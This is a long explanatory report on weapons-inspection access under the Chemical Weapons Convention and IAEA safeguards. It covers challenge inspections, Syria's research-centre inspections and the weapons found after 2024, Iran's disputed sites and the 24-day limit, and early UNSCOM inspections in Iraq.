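Managed access under Part X requires the host to allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to any constitutional rules it has on property and searches. The host may protect anything unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. In exceptional cases it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. It can also ask the inspectors to enter only a set number or percentage of buildings, which the inspectors choose.

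The host can also limit the analysis of samples to checking for chemicals on the treaty's three lists, called schedules, and their breakdown products. This resembles the information barrier that Britain and Norway built, because inspectors can check for weapons without learning a company's recipes. However, the analysis would not cover chlorine, which is left off the lists because industry uses it so widely, but is a chemical weapon when used to attack people. Greengarden notes that chlorine accounted for most of the chemical attacks in Syria.

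A host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the suspicion some other way. It might lift part of a cover, for example, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. This duty applies to every building, container and vehicle that the inspectors could not examine fully. National security is a valid reason for a limit, but the treaty forbids a host to use it to conceal a violation. (Iraq had claimed special limits for what it called sensitive sites in the 1990s, and negotiators later proposed a similar procedure for biological laboratories.)

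John Walker of the British Foreign Office told Tucker's workshop what Britain had learned from trial inspections at its own government sites. The trials were mainly meant to work out how to protect secrets, yet he concluded that the host could offer some form of access to even the most sensitive buildings. He also said that when a host seemed too helpful, the inspectors became suspicious and felt that it was leading them. British and Norwegian inspectors had drawn confidence from a helpful host, so helpfulness can evidently raise or lower inspectors' confidence.

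The reporting rules are fairly favourable to the inspectors. Their report must assess how much access and cooperation they received and whether this let them do their job. The host sees a draft and can ask the OPCW to withhold confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, but the OPCW decides whether to do so. The governments on the Executive Council should therefore at least learn of any refusal to open a building.

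### Consent and warrants in the United States

In most treaties the host is a government, but the inspected building may belong to a company that is not a party to the treaty. In the United States, a set of federal rules, *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, covers this situation. After the OPCW names a site, the American authorities notify the company when they judge it appropriate. The notice must include the reasons the accusing government gave. The company then has four hours to say whether it consents.

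If an American facility does not consent to a challenge inspection, the Bureau of Industry and Security helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant, and the inspection goes ahead on the warrant's terms. American judges issue criminal search warrants only on probable cause, so the accusing country might need evidence that satisfies a judge as well as the OPCW. A court hearing would also take time. The 108-hour limit for undeclared sites leaves some room for one, but inspectors should be inside a declared plant about a day after landing.

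The bureau's staff stay with the inspectors and the observer throughout. The government offers the company a free advance team, if one is available, to help it prepare. Company staff may take a sample while the inspectors watch and give it to the leader of the American escorts, who hands it to the inspectors. This concedes less to the host than Field Test FT-34, where the host owned the laboratory, but the host still handles the sample before the analysts receive it.

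### Why nobody has asked for one

The bureau knew of no challenge inspections by May 2006, and an OPCW summary of its verification work (2019) recorded no requests for one in 2018. The procedure was still untried when Greengarden wrote. States have nevertheless made many accusations. In 2000 the United States said that Iran had several thousand tonnes of chemical agent, and Cuba has accused the United States of breaking the treaty at Guantanamo Bay.

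Governments may be reluctant to request an inspection because the request has to include the information behind it, which may expose a spy or an intercepted phone line. Tucker thought this might be why Washington never followed up on Iran. Governments may also fear retaliation, since the accused can request an inspection of the accuser's own bases. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a member may request an inspection only after it has exhausted every form of consultation, while the European Union says that the treaty encourages consultation without requiring it. The drafting history supports the EU's reading, because the negotiators changed "shall make every effort" to "should, whenever possible, first make every effort".

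Greengarden argued that none of this should have stopped the United States in the case of Syria. Thousands of phone videos had made the evidence of chemical attacks public, a group of countries could have shared the risk of retaliation, and the Executive Council would probably have blocked a baseless counter-request. The videos could show that an attack had happened, but a request has to name a site, so the accuser would still need intelligence about where the weapons were. In April 2018 the United States evidently thought it had such intelligence, since it bombed three sites with Britain and France.

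An inspection that finds nothing may be the bigger worry. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a site is breaking the treaty, and an inspection after five days' notice has a 25% chance of detecting a real violation. If the inspectors find nothing, the government should still be 75% sure, but the accused state will announce that the OPCW has cleared it. Laura Holgate, a former White House official, raised a similar concern about investigations of alleged attacks in Syria. She said that if the OPCW went in and found nothing, Russia could use that to discredit it.

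The procedure may also work as a threat even if nobody uses it, as the American official John Bolton suggested in 2002 when he called it a deterrent. But Tucker reported that some officials and analysts feared it would lose its credibility if it were never used. Syria had a simpler alternative, because the Executive Council could order inspections there itself and no single government had to make the accusation.

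### Eleven rounds at Barzah and Jamrayah

Syria joined the treaty in 2013 to avoid American air strikes after a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people by the American government's count. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. It also declared 26 locations containing 46 facilities, according to the July 2025 edition of the OPCW's monthly report, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*. All the declared chemicals that Syria shipped out in 2014 were destroyed abroad, but chemical attacks continued.

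In November 2016, after a joint inquiry with the United Nations into those attacks, the Executive Council told the OPCW to inspect the Scientific Studies and Research Centre's sites at Barzah and Jamrayah twice a year each. The U.S. Treasury has described the centre as the agency responsible for developing and producing Syria's unconventional weapons. Inspectors were to have "full and unfettered access" to every building and room, which in principle was much better access than a challenge inspection offers.

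The OPCW's *First Inspections at the Barzah and Jamrayah* (2017) records that the inspectors told Syria on 19 January 2017 to expect them on 29 January. Two days before the inspectors were due to leave, Syria asked for a postponement, citing security. The inspections began on 26 February, so Syria had 38 days' notice, more than seven times the maximum for a challenge inspection. Syria was at war and the security concern may have been real, but the delay had the same effect on the evidence either way.

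The inspectors toured each site, chose the buildings they wanted and entered every room in them. Greengarden criticised the OPCW for not explaining why its team lacked access to the other buildings. The OPCW said that the team had selected only some areas for an initial survey and that Syria had opened all of them. A bigger limitation was that the inspectors took only two samples at each site. None of the four samples contained a scheduled chemical, and the team saw no activity that broke the treaty. A second round in November 2017 also found no violations.

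Five months later the United States, Britain and France attacked Barzah with 76 missiles, saying it was part of Syria's chemical weapons programme. Scientists from the centre told reporters they had been making medicines there. Greengarden thought Syria might have kept chlorine at Barzah, or used the long notice to move things out. The American intelligence may also have been wrong. The two clean inspection rounds are only weak evidence of that, because they could have missed anything Syria could move in a few weeks.

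A sample from Barzah in the third round, in November 2018, contained ethyl ethylphosphonate, according to *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons* (2020), published on the website al-bab. This is a Schedule 2 chemical, a class with some lawful uses. Laboratories reported that it could have formed when water broke down a Schedule 1 chemical, a class with little use except as weapons. The inspectors also found construction under way at both sites and told Syria to notify the OPCW before starting any more.

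Syria said it would look into the sample. More than five years later, it had still not given the OPCW enough technical information to close the matter, according to the OPCW's progress report of February 2024. The first two rounds took at most four samples from Barzah in total, if the second followed the same pattern as the first. The later trace shows that those rounds were a poor guide to what another swab might find there, though a single trace does not prove that anyone made a weapon at the site.

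At other sites Syria offered plenty of explanations. OPCW experts found traces of sarin's main ingredients in the soil at al-Sayed, an underground plant that Syria said it had never finished. Officials first suggested that the traces came from second-hand equipment, then that they had travelled on the tyres of trucks. Finally they recalled a secret experiment, ten years earlier, in which a warhead holding two nerve agents had leaked, though they could produce no original documents about it. The experts found none of these stories scientifically plausible. (Al-bab took this account from the journalist Colum Lynch, who had seen a confidential OPCW report.)

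Inspectors found nothing inconsistent with the treaty in their sixth round at the research centre, in November 2019, according to an OPCW monthly report. In September 2022 they noticed a chemical with both civilian and military uses, and in February 2024 the OPCW was still asking where it had come from and what it was for. The eleventh round ran from 13 to 19 November 2024. At two rounds a year, there should have been 16 by then. The pandemic and visa problems account for some of the gap.

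### The expert Syria would not admit

The research centre inspections ran alongside the work of the Declaration Assessment Team, a group of OPCW experts who had been trying since 2014 to establish whether Syria's declaration was complete. The team interviewed officials, took samples and asked for documents. In April 2021 the OPCW began trying to arrange the team's next round of talks in Damascus, proposing to start in May. Syria first replied in August, and offered dates in October.

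In September Syria refused a visa to one member of the team. According to the OPCW's progress report of September 2021, the OPCW replied that the expert had worked in Syria many times over the previous seven years and that Syria had no right to choose the OPCW's experts. The OPCW would not send the others without their colleague. Instead, it invited Syria to a three- or four-day meeting in The Hague, but stressed that this could not replace a visit.

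A host that can veto individual inspectors can exclude the one who remembers what officials said last time. Syria's explanations kept changing, so that memory was valuable, and the OPCW had good reason to refuse to travel without the inspector Syria had rejected. But this refusal also let Syria avoid the whole team by rejecting one person. The treaty bars citizens of the two countries in the dispute from taking part in challenge inspections, which avoids some arguments about bias without letting the host choose among the remaining inspectors.

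Syria also left visa requests for the officer who ran the OPCW's post in Damascus unanswered. The post had no OPCW officer twice in 2021, and the OPCW said these delays also disrupted its planning for the research centre inspections. In January 2024 the experts were back in Damascus and interviewed seven people who had worked on the weapons programme. They noted inconsistencies in what people had told them on recent visits.

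In July 2021 Syria reported that an attack on a former weapons plant had destroyed two chlorine cylinders that were evidence from the 2018 attack on Douma. OPCW inspectors had last seen the cylinders eight months earlier at a site 60 kilometres away. The OPCW asked who had moved them without permission, and by February 2024 it had received no answer.

### What turned up after December 2024

The new Syrian authorities invited the OPCW back within weeks, but told it they did not know which parts of the chemical weapons programme the old government had failed to declare. Other governments and sources had pointed the OPCW to more than 100 suspected locations beyond the 26 declared ones. These suspected locations included airfields, bases and research centres, some of them in ruins.

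In March and April 2025 the inspectors visited four declared and five suspected locations, including Barzah and Jamrayah. Samples from one undeclared location showed signs of nerve agents. By October, according to the OPCW's progress report that month, they had visited 13 locations, nine suspected and four declared, and copied more than 6,000 documents. They thought two of the locations might count as undeclared production facilities. In the same month the Executive Council ended the requirement for twice-yearly inspections at the research centre, though the OPCW can still inspect it when it chooses.

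A sample taken in August 2025 from decaying, buried barrels contained a chemical warfare agent. Inspectors returned to the barrels in January 2026 and found a second agent. They visited a total of eight undeclared locations in November and January, according to another OPCW report (2026). Syria also began handing over boxes of documents in those months.

The largest find came in May 2026 at undeclared locations in the northern coastal and central parts of the country. The OPCW's progress report from that month describes dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syria's mission to the OPCW put the count at 54 bombs like those the Assad government used at al-Lataminah in 2017 and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those it used at Ghouta in 2013, according to the Arabic news site Arab 48 in *سورية*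 ("Syria", 2026). The mission said that Syria was also holding 18 people connected with the programme, including former experts from the research centre.

The OPCW had therefore been right to refuse, for more than a decade, to call Syria's declaration accurate and complete, since it was neither. It had based that judgement on inconsistencies among samples, records and interviews, but had not managed to find the weapons.

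The inspection rounds that found nothing at Barzah and Jamrayah may also have been right. The OPCW's progress reports from July and October 2025 and May 2026 mention no weapons at either site, and the 2018 sample remains the main reason for doubt. But the rounds could never have provided much evidence about Syria as a whole. Suppose someone in 2017 thought there was a 50% chance that Syria had hidden chemical weapons and, if it had, a 10% chance that some were at these two sites. A perfect search of both that found nothing would have lowered the estimated chance of hidden weapons in Syria from 50% to 47%.

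The inspectors made their 2026 finds without the advantage of surprise. In January a United Nations official told the Security Council that Syria and the OPCW were discussing visits to high-priority sites near the coastal city of Latakia, according to the UN's *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. The two sides exchanged diplomatic notes about the plans in April, and the team went in May. Syria would have had months to empty the stores, but it wanted the inspectors to succeed and had documents and former weapons scientists to offer them.

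Syria's new government was exposing the crimes of its enemies, a position few hosts will ever be in. That gives outsiders a reason to check its account too, particularly since Syria's mission said that its own specialists had found the munitions. At the Security Council, Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame, UN News reported in *Syria*. Russia was Assad's main ally and had always denied that he used chemical weapons, so it had its own reasons to object. According to the Syrian mission, OPCW inspectors verified the items before Syria moved them to storage. The evidence from the buried barrels does not depend on Syria's word, because laboratories chosen by the OPCW analysed the samples.

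In early 2026 Syria's army opened an investigation into the loss of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site in the Aleppo area that the OPCW already knew about. Syria was willing to host the inspectors, and the OPCW had asked it to preserve suspected sites, but nobody had sealed this one well enough. In March, threats in the region forced the inspectors to leave the country for several weeks.

In August 2026 the OPCW confirmed that 42 of the undeclared aerial bombs had been destroyed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). By late November Syria had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic edition reported, and earlier that month inspectors had found more equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons. As of May, 19 of the 26 questions the OPCW had raised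 about the original declaration were still open.

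## Nuclear safeguards access and the disputed sites in Iran

Syria had 38 days to prepare for the first inspection of its research centre. Nuclear inspectors can often arrive much sooner, because the two sets of rules that govern their notice periods take into account how quickly a host could remove evidence. One set gives them access to the centrifuge halls of uranium enrichment plants within two hours. The other, the Additional Protocol, gives them access to many other buildings, including some that have never held uranium, at 2 or 24 hours' notice. Iran has tested the Additional Protocol more than any other country. It has kept inspectors waiting for between a few weeks and more than three and a half years, and several sites changed a great deal before inspectors got in.

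### Two hours to open a centrifuge hall

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride so fast that the slightly lighter molecules, which contain uranium-235, collect nearer the middle. One machine enriches the uranium very little, so plants pipe thousands of them together in groups called cascades. Most reactor fuel contains up to 5% uranium-235 and a bomb needs about 90%, but the same machines can make both. Inspectors therefore want to see how the pipes run. Operators want to hide the machines from competitors, and governments fear that an inspector could take the design home to a country that wants a bomb.

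Demetrius Perricos, a senior IAEA inspector, recalled in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview series from the American government laboratory PNNL, that the enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands at first refused inspectors entry. They could work outside the enrichment hall, but from there they could not give assurance that the plant was not diverting uranium or enriching it further than it declared. Britain, the Netherlands, West Germany, the United States, Japan and Australia then spent several years looking for a compromise with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear agency, through the Hexapartite Safeguards Project.

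An American contribution to the project shows how hard people tried to avoid letting inspectors in. In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and working methods for a plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio, and cut them to ten strategies. The cascade floor offered most of the useful evidence but also exposed the most technology, so several strategies kept inspectors off it and put detectors on the overhead cranes, on the roof or behind openings in the wall. The engineers rejected a scheme in which a plant employee would carry a camera around while the inspector waited elsewhere, because the employee could misrepresent what it was filming. They kept the option of letting staff use sealed detectors, but only with a device that could prove where each reading came from.

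In 1983 the project agreed to let inspectors into the halls under an arrangement called limited-frequency unannounced access. The operator must admit them within two hours of a request. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, they may look around, measure radiation, take samples and check or attach seals. Swabbing for traces was added in the 1990s. Inspectors follow a route agreed with the operator and do not see inside the centrifuges, so the rotor design stays secret. The arrangement applies only to plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less.

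In two hours an operator can put away drawings and cover equipment, but can hardly undo a rebuilt cascade. The bigger danger is that inspectors arrive too late. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) calculates how fast a commercial plant could switch to weapons-grade uranium. In its example of a large plant with eight units, one unit is re-piped so that nine of its cascades feed a tenth, while the other seven units supply it with uranium enriched to 5%. The re-piped unit could produce enough for about 12 bombs a month, at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 each. A plant with only one unit and a month's stock of 5% uranium could make more than one bomb's worth in three days. Neither figure includes the time needed for re-piping.

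If inspectors make 12 surprise visits a year at random times, the chance of at least one visit in a period of *t* years is 1 − e^(−12*t*), which is about 9% for three days and 63% for a month. A later visit might still find the altered pipes, but the uranium could be gone. Goldston and colleagues therefore wanted permanent instruments that the IAEA could use to decide when to send someone. They recognized that an operator might evade these instruments by reporting that a unit was shut for maintenance. Their remedies included seals on the ports an operator could use for re-piping, and detectors for hydrogen fluoride, which forms when leaking uranium hexafluoride meets moist air.

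### The reach of the Additional Protocol

The centrifuge rules do not help inspectors at a plant that a state has not declared. The Additional Protocol gives them some access to undeclared places. The IAEA's board approved its model text in 1997, after the discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear programme. By October 2024, 143 states had an Additional Protocol in force, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2024). Hirsch's *The IAEA Additional Protocol* (2004) sets out how inspectors' rights vary with the type of place.

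| Place | Minimum notice | What inspectors may do | Can the state offer a substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any building on a declared nuclear site | 2 hours if they are inspecting the site already, otherwise 24 | Look, take swabs, measure radiation, attach seals | No |
| Mines and stores holding material outside normal accounting | 24 hours | As above, and also count and sample the material and read its records | No |
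| Declared workshops and research sites without nuclear material | 24 hours | Look, take swabs, measure radiation, read production and shipping records | Yes, if it cannot give access |
| Anywhere else the IAEA names | 24 hours | Take environmental samples; look around and measure radiation only if these leave the question open | Yes, including samples from next door |

The two-hour notice rule lets inspectors who notice something odd in one building enter the next before the host has emptied it, and in exceptional circumstances the notice can be shorter. Inspectors have the least access at places the state never declared, where a first visit may be limited to collecting soil or air samples. The IAEA must also give the state a chance to explain before requesting access, unless asking for an explanation would let the state remove the evidence.

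A state can reject an inspector within three months of the IAEA proposing one, and need not say why. The Protocol treats this as an ordinary right, although a similar refusal caused a crisis when Syria denied a visa to one chemical weapons expert. The rules on managed access are better designed, because a state can tell the IAEA when it files its declaration where it may want to limit what inspectors see. This is close to choosing closed rooms before there is anything to hide in them, although the state doesn't have to give this notice.

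The Protocol also covers research that uses no nuclear material, which ordinary safeguards largely ignore. Kerr and Nikitin's 2017 memo for the U.S. Congress, *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, lists the subjects as uranium conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactors and the reprocessing of spent fuel. A state must declare government projects in these fields and make "every reasonable effort" to report private ones. The list omits much of bomb design, such as shaping the explosives or simulating the detonation. The IAEA can ask to visit a military base, but the state need not declare a team modelling an implosion there.

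The Protocol does not specify what happens if a state refuses access. The IAEA's director general can request a special inspection, which may need the board's approval, and the board can refer the matter to the UN Security Council. Iran signed the Protocol in December 2003 but has never brought it into force. It applied the rules voluntarily until February 2006 and again from January 2016 to February 2021.

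### Why uranium is hard to clean up

Twenty-four hours' notice would be far too long if inspectors relied on catching people at work, but it makes more sense for uranium because of environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths or collect soil, and laboratories search the samples for tiny particles.

A particle of uranium oxide one thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about four trillionths of a gram but contains nearly ten billion uranium atoms, enough for a laboratory to measure the share of uranium-235. One milligram of uranium would make about 270 million such particles. If cleaners removed 99.99% of them, 27,000 would remain in cracks and air ducts and on the undersides of machines. Enrichment plants shed particles easily because leaking uranium hexafluoride forms solid particles on contact with damp air. Old particles can still be measured, since uranium-235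 has a half-life of about 700 million years.

This persistence can also mislead, because particles travel on shoes and second-hand machinery. A swab may show that somebody enriched uranium without showing where. Ordinary soil also contains natural uranium, so the laboratory has to judge from a particle's shape and chemistry whether anyone processed it.

Other weapons research leaves much less for inspectors to detect with swabs. A computer simulation leaves files, which the host can delete or carry away. Engineers can use a metal such as tungsten instead of uranium to test how explosives would squeeze a bomb's core, and the explosive residue would look normal at any munitions plant. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had modelled nuclear explosions on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. It relied on documents and intelligence, since swabs could not have detected the modelling.

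### Kalaye Electric, 2003

In February 2003 Iran acknowledged making centrifuge parts at the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran, but said that nobody had used nuclear material there. If that was true, ordinary safeguards gave the IAEA no right to enter, and Iran had not yet signed the Protocol. Iran let inspectors see part of the workshop in March and all of it in May, but did not let them take swabs until August, six months after they first asked. By then they could see considerable alterations to the premises made since March.

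The swabs nevertheless picked up particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. In October Iran changed its account and admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium hexafluoride between 1999 and 2002. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* describes the workshop as the site of Iran's single-machine tests before the work moved to a pilot plant. Iran said the highly enriched particles had arrived on imported second-hand parts. In 2005, after comparing the particles with samples from Pakistan, where the parts came from, the IAEA found that the evidence on balance supported this explanation for most of them.

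Sampling had therefore exposed a false statement despite six months' delay and a renovation. Iran probably had not made bomb-grade uranium at Kalaye, even though highly enriched particles were found there. Because the imported parts were already contaminated, the case also gives little indication of what sampling would have found in a cleaner workshop.

### Lavisan-Shian, 2004

Lavisan-Shian, in north-eastern Tehran, had housed a military body called the Physics Research Centre. Satellite pictures showed that Iran had demolished the site's buildings between August 2003 and March 2004, and it later removed soil. Iran let inspectors in at the end of June 2004, within weeks of the IAEA asking about the site. This was the shortest wait at any of the disputed sites, but it made almost no difference because the buildings were gone before anyone asked to see them.

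The inspectors took soil and plant samples, which contained no sign of nuclear material. The IAEA warned that traces would be very hard to find after the site had been cleared so thoroughly. Iran explained that the Defence Ministry had lost a dispute over the land with Tehran's city government and had to return it. Iran said the centre had worked on protection against nuclear attacks and accidents and had advised the ministry.

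In January 2006 inspectors did find a few particles of natural and highly enriched uranium, on vacuum equipment at a technical university. The centre's former head had acquired the equipment, and it was already elsewhere when the site was bulldozed. Iran again blamed contact with imported centrifuge parts, and in 2008 the IAEA accepted that this was not inconsistent with its data.

The IAEA later concluded from other information that Iran had worked with undeclared uranium metal at Lavisan-Shian in 2003. If so, the 2004 samples came back clean despite a violation. In 2020, the IAEA sought entry to other old sites but did not ask to return to Lavisan-Shian, because it saw no value in testing ground that Iran had scraped and levelled.

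### Parchin, 2012 to 2015

Parchin is a large military complex south-east of Tehran where Iran makes and tests explosives. Inspectors went there twice in 2005, chose a few buildings to inspect and found no nuclear material. In 2011 the IAEA reported information that Iran had installed a big steel chamber in another building at Parchin in 2000, to contain explosive tests relevant to a nuclear weapon. The 2005 visits had not included that building, so they provided almost no evidence about it.

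The IAEA asked to see the building at Parchin in January 2012. Iran said that inspectors had already been to Parchin twice and that the two sides must first agree on a procedure for all the outstanding questions. Satellite images from the years before the request showed hardly any activity around the building. From February 2012 they showed liquid running out of it, workers demolishing nearby structures and removing fences, and earthmovers scraping the ground over a wide area. In August Iran covered the building with a shroud, and later laid asphalt around it.

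Iran allowed sampling in September 2015, three years and eight months after the request, as part of an agreement that accompanied its nuclear deal with the major powers. Iranian technicians took the swabs while IAEA staff monitored them from elsewhere, partly by camera. The director general, Yukiya Amano, and his head of safeguards also briefly entered the building. Amano said the procedure met the agency's standards and protected the integrity of the samples. Critics, including the former IAEA inspections chief Olli Heinonen, objected that inspectors normally take their own samples.

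The American engineers had rejected a similar arrangement in 1981, when they refused to rely on a plant employee with a camera. In the 1967 American test of inspected weapon dismantlement, watching the host's technicians had also failed to prevent cheating. But the objection matters more for a clean result than for an incriminating one. If Iranian staff had reported a clean building, they might have swabbed the wrong places. They had no obvious reason to plant uranium that would embarrass their own government, so incriminating particles would be fairly believable.

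Laboratories found two particles of natural uranium in the samples that seemed to be man-made, which the IAEA considered too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. Amano saw no chamber. Iran maintained that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but the IAEA said in December 2015 that the samples and satellite pictures did not support this. It added that Iran's work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened.

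So the IAEA could reject Iran's explanation but could not prove its own suspicion. Even swabs taken in January 2012 might not have proved it. If the tests used a substitute metal, they would have left no uranium, and the best evidence would have been the chamber itself, which Iran had plenty of time to remove.

### The 24-day limit

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union that was meant to prevent another wait like this. Inspectors could visit the declared enrichment plants daily. To visit an undeclared place, the IAEA first had to explain its concern and give Iran a chance to answer. If it still wanted access, it made a formal request, which started a time limit for resolving the matter.

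Iran and the IAEA then had 14 days to agree on access or another solution. If they failed, a joint commission of the eight parties had 7 days to decide, by at least five votes, what Iran had to do, and Iran had 3 more days to do it. The United States, the three European governments and the European Union held five votes, so Russia, China and Iran together could not block a request.

Opponents in Washington complained that 24 days fell far short of "anytime, anywhere" inspections. The American energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, a nuclear physicist, answered that traces of uranium would still be there at the end. Heinonen, who had worked on the Kalaye case, was less confident. He pointed out that a host could remove small equipment overnight and spend the remaining weeks laying new floors, repainting the walls and replacing the ventilation.

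Swabs at Kalaye still worked after about six months, which supports Moniz's argument about uranium. Heinonen had the better argument about work without uranium. In the earlier worked example, an inspection that found nothing lowered suspicion from 20% to 11.5% when traces had a 0.95 chance of surviving, as uranium might over 24 days. For a simulation or an explosive test with tungsten, that chance might be 0.05, and suspicion would fall only to 19.6%.

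The 24-day limit was still an improvement, because the Protocol had no deadline for settling a refusal and the wait at Parchin had lasted about 55 times as long. However, the period before the formal request had no fixed length, so a host could delay access beyond 24 days by continuing to offer new explanations. If Iran refused access, a party could go to the Security Council and bring back all the UN sanctions, but governments might hesitate to impose such a heavy penalty over one locked building.

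### The two sites opened in 2020

In 2018 Israeli agents took an archive of Iran's old weapons programme out of a Tehran warehouse. The papers led to new questions about several sites. One was a second warehouse, at Turquzabad, which Israel's prime minister named in a speech that September. Iran had been emptying it, but inspectors who took samples in February 2019 found particles of processed uranium.

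On 27 January 2020 the IAEA asked for access to two more places under the Additional Protocol, which Iran was then applying. Both were connected with work before 2004. At Varamin, near Tehran, the IAEA suspected that Iran had processed uranium ore and converted it into other forms. Most of the buildings there had disappeared in 2004. At Marivan, near Abadeh in central Iran, the IAEA suspected that Iran had carried out tests with conventional explosives. Satellite pictures suggested that Iran had begun cleaning up part of that site in July 2019.

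Iran refused both requests, arguing that allegations from a foreign intelligence service did not oblige it to grant access. In June, the IAEA's board called on Iran to cooperate. Iran agreed in late August, describing the access as voluntary, and inspectors took samples at one site that month and at the other in September. They had waited seven or eight months for access, although the Protocol's minimum notice is 24 hours. The IAEA had pursued the dispute through its own board rather than the deal's 24-day procedure. That procedure had also lost one of its five Western votes when the United States left the deal in 2018.

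Samples from both places contained particles of processed uranium. Iran denied any undeclared nuclear work and suggested that outsiders might have contaminated the sites. It later said the particles at Marivan came from equipment at an old mine run with foreign help. In 2023 the IAEA accepted this as a possible explanation, but it did not withdraw its view that Iran had carried out explosive tests at Marivan.

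Uranium particles had again remained detectable after a long delay, this time of more than 16 years. The particles at Marivan, however, could not show what the explosions there were for. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded from samples, documents and satellite images that Varamin, Marivan and Lavisan-Shian had belonged to an organised, undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It also concluded that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material in some of the work. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations.

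### Access since the June 2025 strikes

Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Iran announced on 28 June that it was ending cooperation with the IAEA, according to Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities*. Iran's foreign minister Abbas Araghchi accused IAEA director general Rafael Grossi of malicious intent for asking to visit the bombed sites. Iran's president then put into effect a law suspending cooperation.

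Inspectors returned to some undamaged facilities in the following months. But by November 2025 they had not seen the enriched uranium for five months, according to the Persian-language broadcaster Radio Farda, which cited two IAEA reports. The last estimate, from 13 June, put the stock at 9,874.9 kilograms, of which 440.9 kilograms contained up to 60% uranium-235. If enriched further, the 440.9 kilograms would be enough for about ten bombs.

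The 60% enriched uranium is easy to move. As solid uranium hexafluoride, it would take up only about 130 litres, less than a bathtub, though it has to be divided among many small containers for safety. Environmental swabs can show where people have handled uranium, but they are of limited use for finding this material because a sealed cylinder can pass through a building without leaving any traces. To know how much remains, inspectors have to find the containers and measure their contents.

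A new war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities. In September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but had no access to other facilities, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, which describes the IAEA's November 2026 report. A visit to Bushehr gives no information about the missing stock.

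In that report the IAEA acknowledged that attacks on nuclear sites had created an unprecedented situation. Damaged buildings may be dangerous to enter, and no safeguards rule was written for repeated bombing. But the agency also blamed a lack of cooperation, and said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, which is different from finding that Iran had diverted any. Iran denies wanting a bomb. Grossi proposed "technical and gradual measures" to let inspectors return in stages, but Iran had not publicly accepted a timetable by mid-November.

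The places the inspectors want to see include an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They were due to visit it the next day, when the Israeli attack began. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reported in November that the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained any nuclear material.

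## Weapons inspections in Iraq from 1991 to 2003

In 1991 Iraq had just lost a war over Kuwait, so it had much less room to argue about inspections than Iran, which could spend years disputing which buildings its agreements covered. The cease-fire required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and UN sanctions were to stay in place until it did. The Security Council assigned the nuclear programme to the IAEA and created the UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, to deal with the rest.

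Inspectors worked in Iraq until December 1998. They returned from November 2002 to March 2003, by which time UNMOVIC had replaced UNSCOM. After the American-led invasion that month, an American-led team, the Iraq Survey Group, searched the country for more than a year with no host government to obstruct it. Its findings allow a comparison between what both sets of inspectors found and what Iraq actually had.

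### The right to go anywhere

Iraq accepted the inspectors' terms on 14 May 1991, under an implicit threat of more bombing. The inspectors could enter any site, declared or not, without notice, and Iraq had no right to refuse. They could also copy documents, interview staff, take samples and photographs, install cameras and fly over the country. Tucker (1996), who had served as an UNSCOM inspector, called this the most intrusive international inspection system ever put into practice in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*.

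Iraq tested these rights within weeks. In June 1991, guards at a barracks refused entry to an IAEA team, which glimpsed trucks there carrying calutrons, giant electromagnets that can enrich uranium. The trucks had gone by the time the team got in. American satellites found them at another base, where the inspectors arrived as the trucks were leaving and chased them. Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads.

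On 24 September another IAEA team found papers and microfilm on nuclear weapon design in a building in Baghdad. Soldiers kept the inspectors in the car park and said they could leave only without the documents. The inspectors, led by David Kay, stayed for four days, until Iraq let them take the documents.

Holding out for access did not always work so well, because inspectors watching the exits could not stop anyone burning papers inside. In March 1996 an UNSCOM team looking for missile documents waited 18 hours outside the Ministry of Irrigation, photographing everyone who came and went. When some of the inspectors got in, they found a lit incinerator. UNSCOM's deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, admitted that any incriminating papers had probably gone.

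### Four inspectors at a sensitive site

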